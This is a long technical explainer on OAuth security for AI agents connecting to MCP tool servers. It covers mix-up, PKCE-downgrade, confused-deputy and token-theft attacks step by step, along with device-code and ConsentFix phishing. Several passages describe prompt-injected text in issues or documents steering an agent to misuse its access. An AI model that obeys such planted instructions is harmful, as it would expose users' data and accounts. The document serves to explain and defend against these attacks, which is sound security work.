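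The `state` value protects the user from completing someone else's login. An attacker can log in to the tracker with their own account, keep the resulting code and trick the user's browser into delivering it to the user's agent. If the agent accepts the code, it connects to the attacker's account. The user might then ask it to file a confidential bug report, which the attacker could read. To prevent this, the agent accepts only a response containing the random `state` value it created when it started the login.

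PKCE also stops this attack, because the attacker's code belongs to a different challenge and the agent's verifier doesn't match it. Lodderstedt and colleagues allow clients to rely on PKCE alone here if they have confirmed that the server supports it. PKCE is the stronger protection if an attacker can read login responses, since these contain `state` but not the verifier. MCP still recommends that clients use `state` and discard any response in which it is missing or wrong.

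PKCE is also useful for confidential clients, even though a thief can't redeem their codes without the client's secret. Suppose an attacker steals a user's code from a hosted agent's login. The attacker starts their own login with the same agent and replaces the code in the response with the stolen one. The agent then redeems the stolen code with its secret and connects the user's tracker account to the attacker's session. With PKCE, the server rejects the request because the agent sends the verifier from the attacker's login with the code from the user's login.

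OAuth 2.0 already had a partial defence against stolen codes. The client repeats the redirect address in its token request, and the server checks that it matches the one in the login request. According to Lodderstedt and colleagues, providers very often skipped this check, perhaps because it didn't look important in the specification.

### Mix-up attacks and the issuer check

An agent may deal with dozens of authorization servers, and a malicious MCP server can add one more to the list. In a mix-up attack, the attacker uses their own authorization server to obtain a code that an honest server issued. Applied to the running example, the attack goes like this:

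1. The user connects the agent to a malicious MCP server. Its metadata names `login.attacker.example`, so the agent records that issuer and opens its login page.
2. The attacker's server immediately redirects the browser to `login.tracker.example`. It uses the agent's client identifier and copies the agent's `state` and `code_challenge` into the new request.
3. The user approves, and the tracker's login server sends a genuine code to the agent's callback address.
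4. The agent looks up the server it recorded at the start and sends the code and verifier to the attacker's token endpoint.
5. The attacker redeems both at the tracker's real token endpoint.

The `state` value matches because the attacker copied it, and the redirect address is the agent's own. PKCE fails because the agent sends the attacker the verifier. CIMD makes the second step slightly easier because the agent has the same client identifier on every server. An attentive user might notice a login page for the wrong service, but someone already logged in may see only a familiar consent request.

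The agent needs to identify the server that issued the code. *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification* (RFC 9207), by Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, adds the server's identifier to the login response as the `iss` parameter. In the attack, `iss` is `https://login.tracker.example` but the agent's record contains `https://login.attacker.example`, so the agent stops without sending the code.

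The agent records the issuer, not just the login page it opened, because the issuer identifies the entire metadata document, including both the authorization and token endpoints. An attacker's metadata can list the tracker's real authorization endpoint alongside the attacker's own token endpoint. The browser would then open the right login page, but the agent would send the code to the attacker.

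The `iss` value is not signed. Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett argued that it doesn't need to be, because anyone who can change it can already read the authorization code in the same response and so has no reason to mount a mix-up attack.

MCP's July 2026 revision made the check mandatory for clients. Whether an authorization server supports `iss` is recorded in its metadata under `authorization_response_iss_parameter_supported`. Model Context Protocol distinguishes four cases:

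| Metadata advertises `iss` | Response contains `iss` | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Reject the response |
| No | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Continue |

The third case matters most in the attack above because the agent is then reading the attacker's metadata, and the attacker can leave the field out. The agent still compares `iss` if the tracker's response contains it. RFC 9207 left this case to each client's policy and advised discarding such responses. Under MCP, clients compare the value instead, so that servers that send `iss` before updating their metadata still work.

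The fourth case still allows the attack, because an agent that follows the rules will continue even if the tracker's server doesn't send `iss`. MCP only recommends that authorization servers send `iss`, although its maintainers expect to require it in a future revision.

The comparison is strict, so a client must not ignore differences in letter case, a trailing slash or an explicit default port. The check also applies to error responses. If the issuer is wrong, the client must not display the error text, because an attacker could use it to show the user a message.

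Hosted agent platforms face a broader version of this problem. A platform may connect to many toolkits, some contributed by the public, and may store each provider's endpoints as separate settings with no issuer. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026), a draft that would extend RFC 9700, describes how a malicious toolkit can steal an authorization code meant for an honest one. The attacker then injects the code into their own connection on the platform and uses the honest toolkit with the victim's account. If several companies use the same hosted login service, the attack can work across companies.

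Würtele and colleagues would require these platforms to give every connection its own redirect address and, when a response arrives, to check that the address belongs to the connection the user started. Separate addresses alone don't prevent the attack. A platform can use the issuer check instead, but only if it also looks up the endpoints from the issuer's metadata at run time. A platform that copies the endpoints from that metadata once, into otherwise independent settings, is still vulnerable.

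### PKCE downgrade

Many authorization servers support PKCE without requiring it. They check the verifier only if the login request contained a challenge. An attacker can exploit this against a client that implements PKCE correctly but doesn't check `state`.

Suppose the user's agent has started a login with a challenge and is waiting for the response. The attacker starts a separate login with the same kind of agent on their own computer and deletes `code_challenge` from the request. The server treats this as a login without PKCE and issues a code with no challenge attached. The attacker then makes the user's browser deliver this code to the user's agent. The agent sends the code to the token endpoint with its own verifier, which the server ignores because it has no challenge to check it against. The agent receives a token for the attacker's account, which PKCE should have prevented.

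A correct `state` check would stop this, but Lodderstedt and colleagues found that many clients don't perform one properly. They therefore say the authorization server must reject any token request that contains a verifier if the login request contained no challenge. An honest client never produces that combination, so the rule doesn't block legitimate logins. Servers that require PKCE for every login already comply, since they never issue a code without a challenge.

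### A code that two requests could redeem

An authorization server must invalidate a code after its first use. If a second request arrives with the same code, two parties may have it, so the server should also revoke the tokens it issued for the first request. Otherwise a thief who redeemed the code before the real client would keep access.

In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found a flaw in how Supabase, a platform that provides developers with databases and login services, enforced this rule. Anthropic's *OAuth authorization code single-use not enforced atomically* describes what could happen when two token requests with the same code arrived at almost the same time:

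1. The first request reads the code's database row and finds it valid.
2. The second request reads the same row before the first has deleted it, and also finds it valid.
3. The first request deletes the row and receives tokens.
4. The second request tries to delete the row. The database deletes nothing, but the program treats this as success and issues another set of tokens.

As a result, one user approval creates two independent sessions, each with its own refresh token. The server also fails to detect the reused code as a sign of theft.

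Anthropic rated the severity low. An attacker needs a valid code, its PKCE verifier and the client's credentials, and someone with all three can already obtain tokens with a single request. The finding came from reading the source code, and Anthropic had not reproduced the flaw on a running server.

Anthropic suggested making the check and the deletion atomic, so that no other request can act between them. The program can lock the row before it checks the code, which makes a second request wait, or it can delete the row first and issue tokens only if the database reports exactly one deleted row. Supabase's code for recording the user's consent already used this kind of lock. Anthropic reported the flaw to the maintainers in May. They released a patch on 13 July, and the details became public on 18 August.

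### Logins that an attacker begins

PKCE protects only logins that the legitimate client started. An attacker can choose a verifier, create a login link containing its hash, and send the link to a user. If the user approves and the attacker obtains the code, the attacker already has the matching verifier. The redirect check and the consent page have to prevent this attack.

If the link contains the attacker's own redirect address, an exact comparison with the registered address stops the login. But a desktop agent's registered address points to whatever computer the browser is running on. The attacker can put that address in the link, and the code will arrive on the user's machine. To get the code, the attacker then needs a malicious program on that machine or has to persuade the user to hand it over.

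A phishing campaign in late 2025 tricked victims into handing over authorization codes. *ConsentFix* (Jennings, 2025) reported that the security company Push Security had detected the campaign among several customers. The attackers targeted Microsoft accounts and abused the identity of Azure CLI, Microsoft's command-line program for its cloud services. Victims found a compromised website through a search engine and saw what looked like a routine check that they were human. It sent them to Microsoft's real login page, which then redirected the browser to a `localhost` address containing an authorization code. The compromised website asked victims to paste this address into its page. Those who did gave the attackers the code, which could be exchanged for access to the account.

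The victims never typed a password into a fake page. Those who were already logged in only had to select their account, so passkeys and other strong login methods made no difference. PKCE could not have helped either, because the attackers wrote the login request and would have known any verifier it depended on.

Consent offered little protection here because Microsoft's systems trust Azure CLI by default. Azure CLI can request permissions without an administrator's approval, and companies can't delete or block it. For an unfamiliar agent, users would normally see a consent page, perhaps with the `localhost` warning that MCP recommends. Even that doesn't help much if the user believes the login is part of the website's check.

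After the report, other researchers found more Microsoft programs with the same weakness. NVISO's *ConsentFix (a.k.a. AuthCodeFix)* (2026) examined ways to detect and limit the attack. The attack is hard to detect because the login comes from the victim's usual browser and network address. Jennings suggested looking for Azure CLI logins by people who are neither administrators nor developers, and for later activity from unfamiliar addresses. Attackers have also used phishing with device codes, which let a user approve a login on a separate device.

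Hosted agents have a related weakness that doesn't require the victim to copy anything. The attacker starts a login at the agent and sends the resulting link to a victim. When the victim approves, the code returns to the agent, which has the right verifier because it generated the challenge. If the agent identifies its user only from the `state` value in the link, it connects the victim's tracker to the attacker's account. The attacker can then ask the agent to read the victim's issues.

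Würtele and colleagues found that PKCE alone can't prevent one user from starting a login and another from completing it, since the same client handles both steps. The agent also has to check that the user is the same. The simplest way is to compare the login with the user's existing browser session when the response arrives. That session may not be available, for example when a desktop program opens the login in a separate browser and the company's server receives the response. Before redeeming the code, the server can then either ask the user to log in to the agent again or send the browser back to the program where the login began.

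## Getting tokens without a browser redirect

The authorization code flow needs a browser that can deliver the code to the agent, and a person to approve the request. A remote server running a coding agent may have no browser, and when a job runs at night, nobody is available to approve its request. Employees at a company can log in to each tool server, but with dozens of servers, each person has to go through dozens of consent pages, and the security team controls none of them.

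### Device codes for remote terminals

A developer may run the agent on a remote machine through a text terminal. The agent then waits for the authorization code at `127.0.0.1:51004` on the remote machine, but the browser is on the developer's laptop. After login, the browser looks for that address on the laptop, and the connection fails. The developer can forward the port to the remote machine or copy the failed address from the browser into the terminal. The ConsentFix attackers exploited the second workaround by asking victims to paste the address into a web page.

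The device authorization grant (RFC 8628), published in 2019 for televisions and other devices that are awkward to type on, needs no redirect:

1. The agent sends its client identifier and the scopes it wants to the authorization server's device authorization endpoint.
2. The server returns a long device code, a short user code such as `WDJB-MJHT`, a web address and an expiry time.
3. The agent keeps the device code and prints the address and the user code in the terminal.
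4. The developer opens the address in any browser, logs in, enters the user code and approves the request.
5. Meanwhile the agent asks the token endpoint for tokens every few seconds, using the device code. The server answers `authorization_pending` until the developer decides, then returns the tokens or an error.

The user code has to be short because people type it. Eight characters from a 20-letter alphabet give about 26 billion combinations, which is enough if the server limits the number of guesses.

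Phishing is a bigger danger. An attacker starts the process on their own computer and sends the victim the real web address and the user code, perhaps calling it a meeting code. The victim enters the code on the genuine login page and approves, and the attacker's program collects the tokens. Passkeys and PKCE help as little here as they did against ConsentFix. The victim also has less to do than in ConsentFix, which required them to send an address back to the attacker.

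In February 2025 Microsoft described a campaign by a group it calls Storm-2372, which had been sending device codes in fake Teams meeting invitations since the previous August. RFC 8628 recommends that login pages tell users they are authorizing a device and ask them to confirm that they have it with them. Giving codes a short expiry also helps, though less if the attacker requests the code only once the victim is ready to enter it. Operators can avoid the risk by disabling the device grant for clients that don't need it.

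The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no extension for device codes. Its overview of authorization extensions covers only client credentials and company-managed access, so an agent can use device codes only if the authorization server offers them.

### Agents that act for no particular user

OAuth's client credentials grant lets a program get an access token without involving a user, by proving its own identity at the token endpoint. It suits jobs that don't act for any one employee, such as a nightly count of a whole company's open issues. MCP's authorization rules originally mentioned this grant, but later revisions dropped it. *Support OAuth client credentials flow in authorization* (McAdams, 2025) proposed restoring it, and it is now an optional extension.

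The job can identify itself with a client secret or with a JSON Web Token (JWT), which is signed JSON that the recipient can verify with the signer's public key. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) guide recommends the JWT. It expires quickly, it names one authorization server as its only audience, and the private key never leaves the job. Anyone who steals a client secret can log in as the application, unnoticed, until someone replaces the secret. The guide's code samples also set the issuer in advance, following MCP's rule that client credentials belong to one authorization server.

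By August, Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials* linked to a specification in the project's `stable` directory. According to the project's *MCP Extensions*, an extension now becomes stable only after an independent client and server have worked together and the project has a conformance test for it.

Few finished products seem to use the extension. In July the Model Context Protocol's community-maintained *Extension Support Matrix* listed no clients that support it, although the matrix has gaps. Zuplo, a gateway vendor, reported that month that, according to their documentation, neither ChatGPT nor Claude supports machine-to-machine grants. The extension is therefore mainly useful to teams that write their own agents, and the official TypeScript and Python development kits have built-in support for it.

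Using a JWT still requires someone to store the private key. Workload identity removes that requirement by having the platform that runs the job confirm the job's identity. In *Workload identity federation*, from the MCP server hosting service MintMCP, the job requests a short-lived token from its platform, with MintMCP as the intended recipient, and sends the token with each request. MintMCP verifies the token with the platform's keys and looks up which agent it belongs to.

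MCP has no settled standard for this yet. An Internet-Draft published through the IETF in August 2026 defines a grant that the platform signs on the agent's behalf. It describes MCP's own Workload Identity Federation extension as "proposed".

With either method, the token carries the job's permissions instead of a user's. If the job can read every project, an instruction planted in one issue could cause it to retrieve data from all of the projects, and only the job will appear in the tracker's logs.

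### One sign-in for a whole company

*Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced on 18 June 2026 that MCP's extension for companies was stable. The extension moves the decision about who may use which MCP server to the company's identity provider, the service employees use to log in to work applications. Okta and others call the underlying pattern Cross-App Access.

The Model Context Protocol announcement listed several problems with individual logins. New employees have to connect each service separately. Security teams have no central way to control or record what employees approve. Employees can also connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake, which is easy to do when the login page offers a choice of accounts.

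Suppose a company called Acme uses the identity provider `idp.acme.example`, and both the agent and the issue tracker already accept logins from it. An engineer signs in to the agent with an ordinary browser login, which gives the agent an ID token, a signed statement of who the user is.

The agent can't present this ID token to the tracker, because an ID token is meant only for the application that requested it. Instead, it asks the identity provider for an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), a signed statement addressed to the tracker's authorization server. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, define the request, shown here without URL encoding or the agent's proof of its own identity:

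```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: idp.acme.example

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&audience=https://login.tracker.example
&resource=https://mcp.tracker.example/mcp
&scope=issues:read
&requested_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:id-jag
&subject_token=(the ID token)
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:id_token
```

The identity provider checks that it issued the ID token to this agent. It then applies Acme's policy on whether the agent may act for this engineer at the tracker, and with which scopes. It can refuse, grant fewer scopes or require a fresh login. If it agrees, it returns an ID-JAG with contents like these:

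```json
{
  "iss": "https://idp.acme.example",
  "sub": "U019488227",
  "aud": "https://login.tracker.example",
  "client_id": "https://agent.example/oauth/client.json",
  "resource": "https://mcp.tracker.example/mcp",
  "scope": "issues:read",
  "jti": "9e43f81b64a33f20",
  "iat": 1796400000,
  "exp": 1796400300
}
```

`sub` identifies the engineer, `jti` is a unique number for this grant, and the last two values make it valid for five minutes. The agent sends it to the tracker's token endpoint:

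```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.tracker.example

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:jwt-bearer
&assertion=(the ID-JAG)
&client_id=https://agent.example/oauth/client.json
```

The tracker's authorization server checks the grant and returns an ordinary access token. The engineer never sees a consent page for the tracker. The server can still reject the request or narrow the scopes, because it, not the identity provider, issues the access token.

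### What the tracker has to check

Anthropic gives server operators nine checks to run in order on each grant. They start with the issuer, because the tracker serves many companies and each has its own identity provider. The tracker must find the customer workspace the grant belongs to and compare `iss` with the exact address registered for that workspace. It should fetch the issuer's keys and verify the signature only after that check. The other checks include the grant's type, audience and expiry, and whether `client_id` matches the client making the request.

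The client check rules out Dynamic Client Registration because the identity provider writes a fixed client identifier into every grant, and an identifier the tracker assigned during registration would never match it. A Client ID Metadata Document works well because it gives the agent the same identifier everywhere. Parecki and colleagues note that without one, the identity provider has to record each agent's identifier at each authorization server.

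Whoever runs an identity provider can put any email address in a grant, so an attacker could connect their own provider to a tracker workspace they control and claim to be someone else. Anthropic tells operators to look for the user only within the workspace the grant belongs to. Operators should sign a user in by email only if the service has verified the address or the workspace has verified its domain.

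The final check allows each `jti` only once, so a thief can't reuse a captured grant. This is stricter than the draft by Parecki and colleagues, which lets a client resubmit a grant for a new access token until the grant expires. Claude requests a new grant each time, but a server that follows Anthropic's instructions would reject a grant that another client resubmits.

The draft also recommends the method only for confidential clients. Public clients, such as most desktop agents, should send the user through the normal browser login, although a vendor can run the exchange on its own servers.

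### A stable extension built on a draft

The exchange combines two finished standards. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693) covers the request to the identity provider, and the JWT grant in RFC 7523 covers the request to the tracker. The ID-JAG specification, which defines how the two fit together, is still an Internet-Draft. The IETF's OAuth working group has adopted it. Revision 04, dated 21 May 2026, was set to expire on 22 November, because drafts lapse after six months unless their editors publish a new version.

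The more general draft on which it builds is further along. The IETF (2026) asked for final comments on that one by 11 May.

"Stable" therefore describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP) extension, but not everything it depends on. MCP doesn't allow changes to a published revision of a stable extension, so if the working group alters the ID-JAG format, the extension can adopt the change only with a new revision of MCP.

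### Who approves, and how quickly access ends

With this extension, Acme's administrators can give all engineers access to the tracker at once and see those decisions in one place. They can also remove an employee's access at the identity provider instead of at each service. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes this removal as immediate.

Removing a user immediately stops new grants, but Anthropic warns that access tokens already issued remain valid, so their lifetime determines how long the user keeps access. The example in Parecki and colleagues' draft uses an access token that lasts 24 hours. An engineer dismissed just after the agent renewed such a token could use the tracker through the agent until the next day. Anthropic gives one hour as an example of a short lifetime.

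Short token lifetimes cause the user little inconvenience here. The draft advises authorization servers not to issue refresh tokens for this exchange, so the agent returns to the identity provider for each renewal, usually without involving the user. The identity provider can apply its current policy each time it issues a new grant.

However, employees no longer decide for themselves which systems the agent can access. An engineer who would have declined to connect it to the payroll system may find it connected on first login, because an administrator approved the connection for the whole department. Connecting more servers also lets a successful prompt injection reach more systems. Administrators must choose to limit this, which they can do by approving servers for small groups and leaving out write permissions. The identity provider's records don't cover what the agent does after it connects,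 because tool calls go directly to the MCP server.

The company also depends more heavily on its identity provider. If the provider goes down, agents lose access as their tokens expire. An attacker who takes it over can issue grants for any employee at any server that trusts it. Much of that risk already existed, since an attacker who controls a company's single sign-on can usually log in to the same services as its staff. The extension adds a way to do this for many users without opening a browser.

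### Who supports it

At launch, the Model Context Protocol announcement named these products:

| Role | Support at launch |
|---|---|
| Identity provider | Okta |
| Clients | Claude, Claude Code, Cowork and Visual Studio Code |
| Servers | Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase |

According to the login company WorkOS, the feature had moved from beta to general availability in Claude by August, and Datadog, Notion and Slack had joined the servers that support it. The July support matrix also listed Archestra.AI as a client. Okta reported in June that the official TypeScript and Java development kits supported the exchange and that Python support was in progress. Model Context Protocol's documentation for the Python kit now covers the exchange in *Identity assertion*.

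Adoption is weakest among identity providers. Microsoft was among the adopters named at launch, but for its code editor, not for Entra, its identity provider.

Anthropic offers an option, still in beta, in which Claude signs the grants itself, so a company doesn't need Okta or single sign-on. In each grant, Claude states that the user is a current member of the company's Claude organization. The grant expires within a minute. The tracker must trust Anthropic to identify the user as well as to run the agent, and the company's own identity provider no longer provides a separate check.

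## Limiting a token to one server, and calling a second service

An agent sends its access token to the tool server with every request. If the server is malicious, its operator holds a working bearer token and can try it on other servers.

Suppose a user adds a tool server at `https://tools.attacker.example/mcp`, advertised as producing better issue summaries. Its metadata lists `https://login.tracker.example`, the real issue tracker's login server, as its authorization server. The discovery rules let any server name any authorization server. The user sees the tracker's genuine login page and approves the scope `issues:read`. PKCE and the issuer check don't detect the attack, because the login is genuine. The agent sends the resulting token to the attacker, who presents it to the real tracker and reads the user's issues.

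### The resource parameter and the audience check

The scope didn't prevent this, because `issues:read` describes what the token permits but not where it can be used. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, RFC 8707) adds a `resource` parameter, where the client gives the address of the server that will receive the token. MCP clients must include it in both the login request and the token request.

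In the attack, the agent sends `resource=https://tools.attacker.example/mcp`, because that is the server it is calling. The attacker can't put the tracker's address in the metadata instead, because the client checks that the metadata matches the address it called. The tracker's login server can reject an address it doesn't recognise with the error `invalid_target`. If it issues a token, it should restrict the token to the attacker's address.

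A legitimate token for the tracker might be a JWT with these contents:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.tracker.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "https://mcp.tracker.example/mcp",
  "scope": "issues:read",
  "exp": 1796403600
}
```

`aud` is the audience, which the tracker's MCP server must check on every request. If a token is a random string with no readable contents, the MCP server can query the authorization server about it, and the response can include the audience.

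The address should be as specific as possible. If one host runs separate MCP servers for two companies at `/acme` and `/globex`, either company's server could use a token issued for the whole host to access the other's. Campbell and colleagues also discourage tokens with several audiences, because each recipient can use the token at the others. A client that needs a calendar and a contacts service can get the user's approval for both at once, then use its refresh token to request a separate access token for each.

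### When the authorization server ignores the parameter

MCP clients must send the `resource` parameter even to authorization servers that don't support it. Such a server may ignore it and issue a token based on the scopes alone.

Whether the attack succeeds depends on the audience in that token. If it has none, a tracker that follows MCP's rules rejects the attacker's request, but it also has to reject legitimate users' tokens, so its operator may be tempted to turn the audience check off. If the authorization server gives every token the tracker as its default audience, the token the agent sent to the attacker passes the tracker's check and the attack succeeds.

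The client can't detect the problem. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness, Hanson and Skokan, 2026) explains that OAuth clients aren't supposed to read access tokens, and that reading `aud` wouldn't be enough anyway. The audience may be a broad address for a whole API or an internal name such as `urn:example:api`, and the client has no standard way to match either to the server it is calling. Authorization servers could publish a list of every resource they serve, but according to the paper, this would not scale to large APIs.

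An individual draft proposes that the authorization server state in its token response which resource the token is for. A client could then discard a token issued for a different server than the one it requested. The weakness is that authorization servers have to adopt the change, and those that ignore the `resource` parameter today need an update either way. The draft's March version was due to expire on 24 September.

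Many developers also skip the existing rules. WorkOS reported in September that many MCP implementations still omitted the `resource` parameter, which had been mandatory since June 2025, and the server's audience check.

### Asking for more access when a task needs it

A token works only on the servers named in its audience, where its scopes limit what it can do. MCP clients should start with few scopes and request more as needed, a process called step-up authorization.

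Take a document store at `https://mcp.files.example/mcp`. A user asks the agent to summarise the files in a folder. The store's first 401 response asks for `files:read`, so the agent requests that scope and the user approves it. Then the user asks the agent to save the summary as a new file. The token is valid but doesn't permit writing, so the store returns a 403 error:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
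WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="files:write",
  error="insufficient_scope",
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.files.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp"
```

The agent now has to log in again with more scopes. It should request the union of the scopes it asked for before and the scopes in the error:

```text
scope=files:read files:write
```

If the client requested only `files:write`, the new token might not let it read the folder, and the next read would trigger another login. The server doesn't have to list the old scopes in its error, so under the Model Context Protocol the client is responsible for tracking them. When the user approves, the agent repeats the save request with the new token.

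A server should list every scope the current operation needs in one error, so that the user doesn't have to approve missing scopes one at a time. It must also recognise when a broad scope includes a narrower one. Clients should limit their retries and remember recent refusals, or a user who declined write access could see the same consent page repeatedly. A scheduled job that logs in with its own credentials has no user to ask for consent, so it may give up.

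Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns server operators against publishing every possible scope in `scopes_supported`, because a client may request them all and a thief who steals the resulting token can use all of them. Users may also decline a consent page with a long list of scopes. But asking for one scope at a time interrupts users more often, so the guidance allows a server to add closely related scopes to a request.

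Permissions accumulate under the union rule. After the agent saves one summary, its token still allows it to write files, and an instruction hidden in the next document could cause it to do so. The client can ask for a narrower token later, but the step-up rules don't require it to.

### Permission for one task

Even carefully chosen scopes give the agent more power than most tasks require. A bank can define a scope for making transfers, but that scope doesn't limit the agent to a single transfer of $100 to Bob.

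*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that finer scopes can't solve this. A bank would need a separate scope for each combination of recipient and amount, and some amounts aren't known until the task is under way. To pay a quarter of a credit card balance, for example, the agent first has to look up the balance. An existing OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a client request approval for specific values, but the user has to approve each call. People who face many such requests tend to switch on automatic approval.

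Their alternative, PAuth, treats the user's written task as the permission. In their main example, the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance exceeds $1,000:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and software alongside the agent sends it to both banks' tool servers.
2. Each server uses its own language model to translate the task into a small program. Ordinary code then extracts a rule for the calls that server should expect. Chase's rule allows a payment to the Citi card of exactly the balance divided by four, provided the balance is over $1,000.
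3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a signed record of where the number came from.
4. The agent passes this record to Chase with its payment request. Chase verifies Citi's signature, calculates $300 and accepts a payment of that amount to the card.

If planted text causes the agent to try to pay $301 or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user before proceeding. The agent can't forge Citi's record because it doesn't have Citi's signing key.

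Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. They also wrote 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing amounts or recipients, using unrelated tools, or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 and referred them to the user. When the task descriptions spelled out every detail, all 100 tasks ran without interruption. With the original wording, 71 did, and the other 29 needed the user's approval because they were vague or pointed to information elsewhere, such as a file. The translation cost an average of 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task, depending on the model, and every participating server has to pay for its own.

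These results are promising for well-specified tasks, but the researchers rewrote the vague tasks themselves, and everyday requests are often vague. PAuth also can't predict text that a model will compose. If the user asks the agent to email a summary, the mail server has no expected value to compare it with, so the user has to approve the message.

An agent can avoid some interruptions by looking up missing details and adding them to the task before the user signs it. But a compromised agent could add the attacker's address, and the protection would then depend on the user noticing it before signing. Every server involved also receives the full text of the task, which may include more than the user wants a bank or a shop to know.

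A task can also create new permissions while it runs. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that permission to start a cloud machine doesn't settle what the agent may do with the credentials attached to it, and proposes withholding those credentials until a separate check has established what they allow.

### Why a server can't pass the client's token on

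So far the tool server has held the data itself, but many servers have to fetch data from another company. Suppose the tracker adds a tool that lists the code changes linked to an issue, and the code is on a hosting service with an API at `https://api.code.example`.

The easiest way to build this tool is to forward the token the agent sent, but MCP forbids this, calling it token passthrough. It can work only if one of the services accepts tokens meant for the other. If the tracker accepts tokens issued for the code host, anyone who steals a code host token can use it at the tracker too. If the code host accepts the tracker's tokens, an attacker who breaks into the tracker gets tokens that also give access to the users' code.

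With passthrough, a client can also use its token directly at the code host, avoiding any rate limits or checks on the tracker's server. The code host's logs may attribute the tracker's requests to someone else, which makes incidents harder to investigate. Model Context Protocol advises keeping the tokens separate even in simple proxies, because their operators may need to add controls later.

The tracker's MCP server therefore needs its own token for the code host. To get this upstream token, it acts as an OAuth client of the code host and asks the user for access. The agent's token works only at the tracker, and the upstream token works only at the code host. The server has to store an upstream token for every user, and some operators keep these tokens in a vault.

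If the code host in turn calls a testing service, the testing service may not be able to tell which agent started the request or what the user approved. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found that OAuth handles one-step delegation well but lacks support for longer chains. Planned work on the Model Context Protocol includes delegation using OAuth's token exchange standard.

### The confused deputy attack

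A server that logs in to another service for its users can become a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate access on the attacker's behalf.

Imagine an MCP proxy at `https://mcp.bridge.example` that makes the code host's API available as tools. The code host knows the proxy by one fixed client identifier, `bridge`, whichever agent is using it. The proxy also runs its own authorization server, where any agent can register through Dynamic Client Registration (DCR). An attacker can exploit this combination:

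1. The user connects a genuine agent through the proxy. The code host asks whether `bridge` may have access, the user agrees, and the code host saves a cookie in the browser so that it needn't ask again.
2. The attacker registers a client with the proxy and gives `https://attacker.example/callback` as its redirect address.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts a login at the proxy for this new client.
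4. The user clicks the link, and the proxy sends the browser on to the code host with the identifier `bridge`.
5. The code host finds its cookie and skips the consent page.
6. The proxy completes the login and sends its own authorization code to the attacker's address.
7. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and uses the proxy to read the user's code.

The user has not approved the attacker's client. PKCE doesn't help because the attacker started the login and has the right verifier. Requiring an exact match on the redirect address doesn't help either, because the attacker registered that address.

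The proxy can prevent this by asking for consent itself before it sends the browser to the code host. It must record which clients each user has approved, because a general record that the user has consented would let the attacker's client through. Its consent page must show the client's name, the code host permissions the client wants and the redirect address. The address is the most useful of these to a suspicious user, since an attacker can register any name. The proxy must also prevent other websites from embedding the page in a frame, where they could trick the user into clicking "Approve".

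MCP's July 2026 revision deprecated DCR, but the attack still works on proxies that support DCR. A proxy that accepts any Client ID Metadata Document needs the same consent page, because an attacker can publish such a document too.

### Protecting the state parameter

While the user is at the code host, the proxy has to remember which agent started the login and where to send the result. It could put this routing data in the `state` parameter, which the code host returns unchanged:

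```json
{
  "client_id": "c-7f31",
  "redirect_uri": "http://127.0.0.1:51004/callback",
  "code_challenge": "E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM"
}
```

Base64url encoding makes this data look random but doesn't protect it. An attacker could replace all three values with their own and send the user a link to the code host's login page, bypassing the proxy's consent page. The code host would detect its cookie and return the altered `state` to the proxy, which would send the authorization code to the attacker. The proxy therefore has to sign the data, or keep it on the server and use a random `state` value to look it up.

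Signing the `state` isn't enough on its own. The attacker can start a login in their own browser, approve their own client on the proxy's consent page and copy the link that leads to the code host. The `state` in that link has a valid signature. If the user opens the link, the proxy receives the user's login with the attacker's routing data.

To prevent this, the Model Context Protocol requires the proxy to tie `state` to the browser where the user gave consent. After the user approves, the proxy stores the value in a secure cookie or a session. When the login returns, the proxy rejects the response unless its `state` matches the stored value. The attack fails because the matching cookie is in the attacker's browser, not the user's. The proxy must not set the cookie before approval, or a browser that had only opened the consent page could pass the check. Each value works once and should expire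 quickly, for example after ten minutes.

### Giving a server a login or key through the browser

The tracker's server still needs a way to get the user's permission to access the code host. It might not need that access until partway through a task, when the agent first calls the tool for linked code changes. If the user typed an API key into the chat, the key would enter the model's context.

MCP's feature for requesting information from users is called elicitation. In form mode, the client shows the user a form and sends the answers to the server, so the client sees everything the user enters. Servers must not use form mode for passwords, keys or tokens. URL mode, which GitHub's local server uses for its login, moves the exchange to a web page. The server replies to the tool call with a request like this:

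```json
{
  "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "mode": "url",
    "url": "https://mcp.tracker.example/connect/code-host",
    "message": "Connect your code host to list linked changes."
  }
}
```

The client shows which server is asking, displays the page's full address and waits for the user's consent. It must not fetch the page in advance, and must open the page in a browser whose contents neither the client nor the model can inspect. The user then logs in to the code host, which sends an authorization code to the tracker's server. The server exchanges the code for tokens and stores them under the user's identity. If the code host uses API keys instead, the user can enter one on a page hosted by the tracker.

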